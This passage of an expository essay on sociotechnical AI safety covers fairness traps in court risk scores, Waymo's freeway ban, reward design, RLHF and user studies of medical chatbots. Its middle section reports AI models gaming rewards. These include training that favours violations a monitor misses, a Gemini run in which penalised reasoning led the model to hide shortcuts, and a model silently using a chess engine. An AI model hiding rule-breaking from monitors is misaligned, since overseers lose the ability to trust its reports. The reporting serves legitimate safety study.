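| Total in detention | 335 (33.5%) | 405 (40.5%) |

The two groups receive identical treatment in the data frame, but in the sociotechnical frame there is a gap of seven percentage points, or 70 people, although the tool has not changed. A vendor would have kept a promise of equal recommendations but broken a promise of equal detention. The gap doesn't prove that the judge is biased, since the judge may know something about the Group B cases that the tool does not take into account. But an analyst who examines only the tool will not find the gap and so cannot investigate it.

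An engineer could respond by including the judge in the calculation. If the tool recommended detention for only 21.8% of Group B, the judge would detain those 218 people and another 117 by overriding the tool, for a total of 335, the same as in Group A. The tool would then recommend detention at different rates for the two groups so that the court detained them at the same rate. This correction would work only while the judge's habits stayed the same. If a new judge followed every recommendation, the court would detain 30% of Group A and 21.8% of Group B.

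### The five traps

Selbst and colleagues name five mistakes that come from leaving out the social setting. The vendor who promised equal detention made one of them, the framing trap, by guaranteeing something about a whole system after modelling only part of it. Judges do not follow risk scores consistently. Some ignore them, some depart from them in biased ways, and some show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A guarantee that doesn't account for these responses may be worthless.

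A tool that works in one social setting may fail in another, a problem known as the portability trap. Computer scientists value code that works anywhere, and some have designed a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier, whether it sorts job applicants or defendants. But the assumptions behind a definition of fairness may hold for one employer and fail in a court, or hold in one court and fail in another. Engineers have methods for adapting a model to a new setting, but these treat the change as a shift in the statistics of the data, which poorly describes a different law or a different kind of judge. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for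 the electricity.

The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition of fairness as its full meaning. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a widely used risk score, made errors at different rates for different racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Both were using reasonable definitions, and mathematicians have proved that a tool cannot generally satisfy all such definitions at once. Mathematics also cannot determine which definition to use. An employer and a court might reasonably care about different errors, because wrongly passing a weak applicant wastes an hour on an interview, whereas wrongly rating a defendant as dangerous may keep an innocent person in jail.

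Fairness also depends partly on how a decision was made, which a formula about outcomes leaves out. American regulators use an 80% rule to look for discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold. Researchers have turned this rule into a mathematical measure of bias, but in law, falling below the threshold is only the first step in a case. The employer can answer that the selection test was relevant to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. People also disagree about what fairness requires, so a programmer who writes one definition into code takes a side.

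Even a tool with a good definition changes the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous or resist it because a private company produced it, and their response may change after they have seen hundreds of scores. Defendants can adapt too. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and anyone who guesses that an honest answer will count against them has a reason to lie. If the tool's designers assumed honest answers, its predictions will get worse. A score can also shift a court's priorities. Judges sentence people for several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score for dangerousness quantifies only one, keeping the offender away from the public. Over time, such changes can alter the data that developers use to train the next version.

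The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be a technology. A designer who starts with a risk score and adds the judge, the lawyers and the police one by one may model the court well without ever asking whether it needs a score. If the aim is to hold fewer people before trial, a legislature could presume release for everyone accused of a nonviolent crime, and the court would need no score for them. Selbst and colleagues think that further modelling will not help when people keep contesting what counts as fair, or when the setting is too complex to measure. In the second case, they recommend "heavy resistance" to introducing the technology.

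The five traps are a classification built on examples, and Selbst and colleagues do not measure how often designers fall into them or how much harm follows. The framing trap has the firmest basis, because it is largely a matter of arithmetic that a guarantee about recommendations does not carry over to decisions. The ripple effect trap is harder to use in advance. It gives a designer good reason to expect that judges will change their behaviour, but the designer would have to run a trial to find out in which direction.

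### Driverless cars on the freeway

Engineers of driverless cars write down the system's boundary as an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which they intend it to work, such as places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. California requires companies to submit one for approval. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the domain for Waymo, a driverless taxi company. It covers freeways, city streets and rural roads at all speed limits and all hours, in any rain or fog, but excludes widespread snow or ice on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its domain, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

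On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the one on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, quotes a department spokesperson who described the freeway service as "an imminent hazard to public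 safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

In June, Waymo had already recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such incursions, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes how some of the cars had driven past signs that closed the ramp. The company paused its freeway rides, worked on the fault and resumed the rides later in the year.

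Yet Waymo's safety record is very good. On its safety page, Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 per million that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, independently found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, as Streetsblog USA (2026) reported, and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

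Both the record and the ban make sense, because Waymo's figure counts only crashes that hurt someone. A car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody isn't counted. Even a run of serious accidents in construction zones would barely change the figure. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, and Waymo had about 182. If each of the 13 incursions had injured someone, Waymo's total would have been 195, and the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

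The human figure also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is a poor guide to whether the cars are safer than people there. The average measures how many injuries the fleet causes overall, whereas the department wanted to know whether a car would respond correctly when road workers were standing in its lane. Millions of good miles elsewhere don't affect the result of that test, just as the safety value function depends only on the worst moment. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, draw the boundary more widely still in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*. They point out that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger or a bystander without the car hitting anything.

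The operational design domain did not help much, because its approved description covers freeways at all hours without mentioning construction closures or police traffic breaks, so both fall inside it by default. The fallback, a safe stop, works only if the car's software detects that something is wrong, and software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will keep driving. The domain's description also permits driving in all rain but does not mention the effects of rain on the road. Anderson reports that in November one Waymo car stopped in the middle of a flooded street in the San Francisco area and another was stranded at an intersection.

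A sociotechnical researcher would add the road crews and the police to the system. When officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, they rely on drivers to understand the convention and stay behind, and the car has to follow it too. California rules announced in April 2026 give emergency officials a more direct method, letting them order a company to move its fleet out of an area, or keep it out, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This electronic barrier suits a fire or a long closure, but it would probably be less useful for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over in minutes. The rules also set standards for the staff who assist the cars remotely, according to Sierra Daily News.

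However, the department wants an engineering result before it reopens the freeways, and Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It took a wider view of the system to see why a closed lane mattered when nobody had been hurt, but much of the remedy will have to be in the car.

### How wide is wide enough?

Engineers can reply that every analysis needs a boundary, and that a wider one has drawbacks, most obviously a loss of precision. An engineer can run the court tool on 2,000 files and count its recommendations exactly, but has to estimate how the judge will behave. If a judge overrides 5 of the first 35 recommendations to release, the long-run override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. A court with twenty judges would need twenty such estimates, and they would go out of date as the judges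 got used to the tool.

A wider boundary also makes a model less portable. The more closely it fits one court, the less useful it is in another, and a small county may not be able to afford its own. Waymo's figures show a milder form of this difficulty. The company reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own cars performed similarly in the two cities, with 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the human drivers, whose rates were 6.71 and 2.49. A city considering the cars can't assume that it will get the 82% reduction. Waymo considers its technology "highly transferable", but says that it validates the cars in each new area before they operate there without a driver. This is a sensible answer to the portability trap, and cheaper than designing a new car for every city, but the testing has to include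 unusual situations as well as common ones.

The harder objection is that "include the context" has no obvious stopping rule. Once the boundary includes the judge, a critic can ask about the prosecutor who chose the charge, the police who chose whom to stop, and the bus service that makes some defendants late for court. All of them affect who ends up in jail. If an analysis must include them all to be adequate, no analysis will be, and critics could use the demand to block any tool they disliked.

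Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so they ask instead for at least one technical element and one social element inside the boundary. The idea comes from the sociologist John Law, who used the term "heterogeneous engineering" for planning the human and mechanical parts of a system together. They also want designers to state which parts they included, so that everyone knows how far a guarantee of fairness extends.

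"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" turns the five traps into a checklist and suggests working through it in reverse order. The designer first asks whether a technical solution is appropriate at all, because someone who has already built the tool is unlikely to ask. The next questions are whether the tool will change the problem it is meant to solve, and whether its definition of fairness leaves room for procedure and disagreement. The designer then checks that the model fits the place where people will use it and that it includes the right people. For a court, the recommended measures include a pilot study to see whether judges follow the scores and a formal way for defence lawyers to challenge them.

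The requirement to include one social element sets a minimum but no upper limit, and a designer could meet it by adding the judge while still ignoring the police. Later in the paper, Selbst and colleagues make a more useful suggestion when they ask designers to identify the particular decision to which a fairness criterion applies. The boundary can then depend on the claim being made. If the claim is that the tool recommends detention equally often for both groups, the system need only include the tool. A claim that the court detains both groups equally often requires including the judge as well. To claim that the court treats people who behave alike in the same way, designers must also include the police, since arrest records determine how each group's behaviour looks in the data.

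Once the claim is fixed, the designer can work out how much an outside influence matters. In the detention example, the tool recommends release for 70% of each group and the judge follows every recommendation to detain, so:

gap in detention rates = 0.70 × gap in override rates

The judge's override rates differ by 10 percentage points, which produces the gap of seven. If the vendor promises a gap of no more than two points, the override rates may differ by at most about 2.9 points. The vendor can write this limit into the guarantee as a condition, and the court can check it every month without a theory of how judges think. This resembles the if–then certificate that Bajcsy and Fisac hope for, and it keeps much of the precision that a wider boundary could lose. A designer can stop adding context when each influence left outside the boundary is either too small to break the claim or is included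 in the claim as a condition that somebody will monitor. The method still fails if nobody thinks of an influence, or if people know about it but leave it out of the written conditions, as with road closures.

The advice to resist technology in settings too complex to model is less convincing. A court is just as complex without a risk score, so it is equally hard to establish that leaving the court alone is fairer. Selbst and colleagues also ask designers to compare a tool with the existing human process, which seems a better guide than a general presumption against building. Researchers found that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, without needing a complete theory of how humans drive. Likewise, if a pilot study found that a court with a risk score jailed fewer people, treated groups more equally and had no more missed hearings, that would be a good reason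 to use the score, even if the model left out much of how the court works.

General-purpose AI models make the boundary harder to draw. A risk score is built for one decision, but a chatbot's developer doesn't know whether the next user will be a judge, a nurse or a child doing homework. Selbst and colleagues treat reuse in many settings as a trap, but it is the main reason a general-purpose model is valuable. The developer can't complete the part of the checklist that requires modelling the actual setting. That work falls to the hospital or court that adopts the model, which knows its own staff and procedures but often has little access to how the developer trained and tested it. The developer can still measure properties that matter nearly everywhere, such as how often the model invents facts, and can publish the uses it has tested. But "all roads at all hours" was already too broad a description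 to identify the closed lane, and a chatbot's range of uses is much broader.

Andrus and colleagues apply the traps to AI safety research, which they describe as the most general of the three branches they compare. They argue that researchers in each branch often avoid a trap by deferring a risk rather than resolving it. Specialists in fair machine learning have become more willing to conclude that some uses of AI, such as facial recognition by police, should not go ahead, which is one way out of the solutionism trap. AI safety researchers have concentrated on whether a system's objective matches that of the relevant people, or of humanity as a whole. This framing is general enough to apply to any system in any setting, but it defers the question of what the objective should be when those people want different things.

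## Who decides what the system should aim at

A thermostat's owner sets its target by turning a dial to 20 °C. There is no dial for "sort patients well" or "be helpful", so developers have to express what they want in a form a computer can use. They commonly do this in four ways, and most large systems combine several.

A reward is a number that the system is designed to maximise. The hospital program might earn one point for each urgent patient it flags and lose 0.01 points for each false alarm. A constraint is a limit that the system must not break for any amount of reward, such as the budget in the shopping example. Developers can also write principles in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the results. The fourth way is to train a second neural network, called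 a reward model, to predict which answers people would rate highly.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that constraints leave a large region of behaviour that is "not-unsafe" without being especially good for anyone. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question breaks no safety rule. Rewards give a direction, but somebody has to choose the numbers. With a cut-off of 60, the hospital program flags 190 urgent patients and raises 600 false alarms. At a penalty of 0.01 points per false alarm, this earns 184 points, while a cut-off of 50 earns 185. If the penalty is 0.02 points instead, the cut-off of 60 scores higher, with 178 points against 174.

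### Training on human ratings

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers estimate one from people's judgements. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually goes like this:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example answers written by people.
2. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Raters do this for thousands of questions.
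3. Developers train the reward model to give every answer a score, so that the differences between scores match the raters' choices.
4. The chatbot produces new answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.
5. People rate some of the new answers, and developers use these ratings to update the reward model.

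The usual formula for step 3 is:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split.

Nosrati and colleagues treat the ratings as the measurement in this control loop, but for most of the training the reward model, not a person, acts as the sensor. It does this repeatedly in step 4, and people recalibrate it only when developers reach step 5. The loop also lacks a set point, such as the 20 °C at which a thermostat switches the heater off, so training can always push the chatbot towards a higher score.

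The ratings may matter less than this description suggests. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from the initial training on text combined with the training on example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If so, the people who write and select those examples have more influence over what the system aims at than the raters do.

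### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. Reward models have the same problem. Suppose the rated answers were all between 50 and 300 words long, and people usually preferred the longer one because it was more complete. A reward model could match those ratings well by adding points for length. Training would then push the chatbot towards 2,000-word answers, which score higher still. Readers would hate them, but the reward model would have no data to correct the error because raters had never seen answers that long. The penalty in step 4 helps by keeping answers close to the kind that people rated, but it also limits how much the chatbot can improve.

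When a model acts as an agent, the imperfect measure is often a monitor that looks for broken rules. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training that rewards an agent for completing a task and penalises it for violations the monitor detects. Training favours breaking a rule whenever:

reward from breaking it − (chance of detection × penalty) > reward from obeying it

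For example, suppose a finished task earns 10 points. An agent that obeys the rules finishes 40% of the time and averages 4 points. One that breaks them finishes 90% of the time and averages 9. If the monitor catches 20% of violations and the penalty is 20 points, the rule-breaker loses 4 points on average and still scores higher, with 5. Raising the detection rate to 30% cuts its average to 3, so obeying the rules scores higher. But the agent may also get better at avoiding the monitor during training. If the detection rate falls to 10%, the rule-breaker averages 7 points.

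Baum concludes that an agent trained this way can learn to treat safety rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what its developers want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to respect the rules in only one of them. This analysis of incentives shows what training can favour, but not how often it happens.

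Google came across a case by accident when, in one training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, as measured by how often the related vocabulary appeared, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

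If the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent shortcuts rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty did not reach the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made shortcuts more common, since models often discover more of them as training goes on.

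Anthropic has made similar mistakes several times, accidentally training against its models' chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns that such accidents can hide bad behaviour or make deliberate misbehaviour look like an error. It adds that Anthropic's own case for the safety of its models did not depend much on reading their reasoning.

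Some apparent cheating results from vague instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure "your ability" to play chess. Astra used a chess engine, a separate program that plays far better than any person, in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. Astra did not use the engine in any of the next five games, and lost. Five games is a small sample, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is much too large to be chance. Under the original instruction, a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them among its abilities.

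The problem may also be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Google's experience gives developers good reason to check the finished work as well as the model's account of it.

### Targets that people dispute

Hoang could fix the chess test with a paragraph because nobody had much at stake in the meaning of "ability". In the hospital, the two cut-offs earn the same reward when the penalty for a false alarm is 0.012 points. Choosing a lower penalty means deciding that catching one more urgent patient is worth at least 83 extra false alarms. Researchers could settle part of the argument by measuring how many other patients get worse while nurses deal with those alarms, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh one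 missed heart attack against a longer wait for hundreds of people.

Asking the nurses doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose 60 out of 100 prefer the lower cut-off. The formula for reward models turns that 60% preference into a score difference of about 0.4. The difference would be the same if all 100 nurses were unsure and each had a 60% chance of choosing the lower cut-off. The hospital therefore can't tell from the score whether the nurses disagree or share a slight preference. If they disagree, a system that maximises the score will choose the option the majority prefers every time.

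*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) bases its criticism of AI safety research on the difference between "normative uncertainty", where a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it, and "normative indeterminacy", where people have no agreed standard. More data can reduce uncertainty, but indeterminacy calls for a decision. Dobbe and colleagues regard that decision as political because the people affected have different interests and unequal power.

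Dobbe and colleagues trace the confusion to vagueness about what "safe" means, which they explain with an old puzzle. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that an exact number of grains marks the boundary, even if nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues see the same assumption in research that tries to infer people's true preferences from their behaviour. Others hold that even complete knowledge of the world would not reveal a boundary. People who think of values this way tend to favour refusal, such as rejecting facial recognition outright. A third group says a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one, so Persians and Romans could draw the line in different places without either being wrong. This view fits work on fairness measures and technical standards, which settles on a definition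 and then checks whether outcomes meet it.

Dobbe and colleagues find each approach incomplete. Preference learning works badly when people's behaviour is hard to observe, or when observing it would mean spying on them. Refusal blocks a bad system, but it is unclear how that leads to a better one. Agreeing on definitions leaves the disagreement to whoever has to apply them, which is close to the formalism trap Selbst and colleagues describe.

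The term "hard choices" in the title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal either. A choice between two careers can be like this. The paper's forerunner, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), includes Chang's answer for an individual, who can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. A hospital can't do this so simply, because the disadvantages of the commitment may fall on someone other than the manager who makes it.

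Dobbe and colleagues therefore ask developers to make commitments to the people a system affects and to keep channels open for their objections. They divide the work into four practices:

- Sociotechnical specification means stating whom the system serves, what it is for, and how people will evaluate it and hold it to account.
- Featurization covers what the system can represent, such as whether a patient's pain counts in the urgency score.
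- Optimization covers what it means to do the task more efficiently or more appropriately.
- Integration gives users, managers and regulators the means to oversee how the system performs in practice.

These practices form a cycle, and a hard choice at any stage should send the developers back to the specification. Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to treat dissent as feedback. Unlike an ordinary error signal, which measures how far a system is from its target, dissent is an objection to the target itself.

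This is a useful addition to the control loop, but Dobbe and colleagues present it as a conceptual framework and offer no evidence that developers who follow it build better systems. They also leave open how much weight an objection deserves. Nearly every hospital policy has opponents, and if developers revisited the specification after each complaint, they would never finish.

### What alignment researchers measure

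In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined how researchers specify socially desirable behaviour for language models. They started with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computers and language. They kept the 1,089 that contained at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" or "feedback". They then grouped these automatically by topic and removed the groups on other subjects, such as medicine and writing code, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment, of which 281 dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus.

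| How the papers frame alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising for people's preferences | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultures | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Factual reliability and consistency | 17 |

The annotators labelled the behaviour that each paper was trying to produce, and their most common label was "underspecified". In the 32 safety papers, Dönmez and Falenska found that the social element was typically a set of harmful prompts, a target for refusals or a scoring guide. Researchers often took these standards from existing datasets without checking whether they suited another population. A model that refuses 98 out of 100 harmful prompts scores 98%, but whoever wrote the prompts decided what counted as harm. Dönmez and Falenska describe this approach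 as typical but don't count how many of the papers use it.

Annotators probably labelled too many papers "underspecified", because they judged them from titles and abstracts. A paper that defines its target carefully on the third page would still receive the label. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all 66 papers on values, morals and culture, but only a selection of the rest.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. All the papers cite at least one of four influential works on AI alignment. Three of those works centre on learning from human feedback, so the sample was bound to contain many papers about preferences, but this doesn't explain the missing definitions as easily.

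Vague targets can also hide conflicts between researchers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, give the example of making chatbots invent fewer facts. Researchers who worry about misinformation would welcome this change. Those who worry that a future AI could seize power may object unless other safeguards come with it, because it also makes the system more competent. Both groups call their aim "alignment". Jha and colleagues ask researchers to say which ideal they are pursuing and to distinguish it from the proxy they use in an experiment.

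### Choosing without agreement

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that even if people will never agree on a target, developers can still look for a fair way to choose one, and should align AI with the principles that come out of that process. A patient who waits longer under the new cut-off might still accept it if patients had a real say in choosing it. Gabriel and Keeling reject simply having an AI follow its user's intentions, or a list such as "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither justifies the system's conduct to people who hold different beliefs.

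People also disagree about what makes a process fair. They would have to decide who takes part, whether experts get extra weight, and how the process should work for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. But people often disagree less about procedure than about substance. For example, voters who want opposite tax policies mostly accept the same election.

Engineers can also manage conflicting objectives without ranking them. Suppose the nurses will accept at most 1,000 false alarms a month and a patients' group will accept at most 8 missed cases. If a cut-off of 55 produces 820 false alarms and 7 misses, it satisfies both groups, and they don't have to agree on how many false alarms are worth one missed case. The hospital can revisit the limits in six months, since using the program may change what people want. Dönmez and Falenska suggest a layered version for language models, with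 fixed rules against serious harm, deception and coercion at the base, local norms above them, and personal preferences on top. Laukkonen and colleagues also want users and communities to choose the goals their systems pursue.

This works as long as the limits overlap. If the nurses would accept at most 700 false alarms and the patients' group at most 5 misses, there might be no cut-off that satisfied both, and the hospital would again have to choose between them. Personal settings don't help here, because all the patients wait in the same queue. They are much better suited to a chatbot's tone, where one user's choice doesn't leave anyone else worse off.

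While people wait for agreement, a system in use still embodies some target, whether or not anyone has debated it. Dobbe and colleagues quote earlier researchers: "values emerge, whether you look for them or not". If the hospital postpones the discussion, the program will keep the cut-off of 60 that came with it, and the vendor will have made the decision. Engineers therefore can't stay neutral by leaving values out. Keeping the program out wouldn't let critics avoid the choice either, because nurses who sort patients without it also trade missed cases against wasted time, and they may do so differently on each shift.

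OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, combines several of these approaches. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes reorganising the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that the models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations that no instruction covers.

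In control terms, the boundaries are constraints, and the five values replace many small rules with a broader target. A broader target should make the models more useful in situations nobody foresaw, though it also makes their behaviour harder to check. A tester can count how often a model crosses a firm boundary, but two testers may disagree about whether an answer showed "care". OpenAI is exploring ways to teach its models why the principles matter. If this works, it would address Baum's worry about agents that treat rules as obstacles.

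Publishing the document lets outsiders see the target and object to it, which they could not do if the target existed only as scores inside a reward model. OpenAI still decides which boundaries are firm and which objections to act on. Users can change much of the model's behavior through their instructions, but a patient whose hospital uses the model doesn't instruct it and so lacks that influence.

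## What happens when people use or supervise the system

A developer can choose a target carefully and show in tests that a model meets it, but the outcome still depends on what people do with the model's answers. The hospital program might score every patient correctly while the nurses misread the scores or learn to ignore them.

### Three levels of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts safety tests into three levels by how much of the setting they include. Capability evaluation examines the model in isolation, including its outputs, training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation studies people using the system, including whether it works better for some than for others and whether they trust it too much. Systemic impact evaluation examines the system's effects on the institutions, economy and natural environment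 around it.

Misinformation is the paper's worked example. A capability test counts how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether readers believe the errors depends on who they are, why they are reading, and whether the product labels its output clearly, so researchers need to run experiments with readers. Effects on public trust in the news also depend on other factors, such as whether a country has working fact-checkers. A model that gets 5% of its facts wrong may mislead fewer people than one that gets 1% wrong, if people have stopped checking the second model's output.

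Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 that had been applied to generative AI systems. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. These figures count each test equally, however much effort it took, so a list of prompts that runs in an hour counts as much as an experiment with a thousand people. Some imbalance is therefore inevitable, but this one is very large.

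A later count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined over time. One developer said in an interview that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. But the study covered only properties that a developer can assess without knowing how people will use the model, so it doesn't show whether the 9.1% has grown.

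Other evidence suggests it hasn't grown much. In health care, a review of 519 studies of language models found that only 5% used real patient data, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) still describes capability benchmarks as the dominant standard.

Even tests that involve people often use them only to grade answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how Google asked experts whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The test did not measure how much more a malicious person could do with the models than without them.

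### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment at the second level. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case.

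The researchers, based mainly at the University of Oxford, then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

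When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases.

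The transcripts show where the information went missing.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, the success rate fell from 95% to 69% because of what happened in the conversation. The larger drop, from 69% to about a third, happened because users left the right suggestion out of their final answers.

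Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information that a doctor would have asked for, and only 7 of those users supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

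Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% on the exam while the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and did poorly on different scenarios. This is a reason for caution about safety filters tested only with simulated users, such as the driver in Pandya and colleagues' advice experiment.

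The experiment has weaknesses. Naming the condition matters less than choosing the right action, since someone who calls an ambulance for "a terrible headache" will still get treatment, and the models did not make participants' choice of action worse. The participants were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms and were not ill themselves. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The models also date from 2024. Current ones are much more capable and may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but users would still have to recognise good advice. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap.

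Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a much more impressive result with MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" work on a case together as a panel. In a simulation, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

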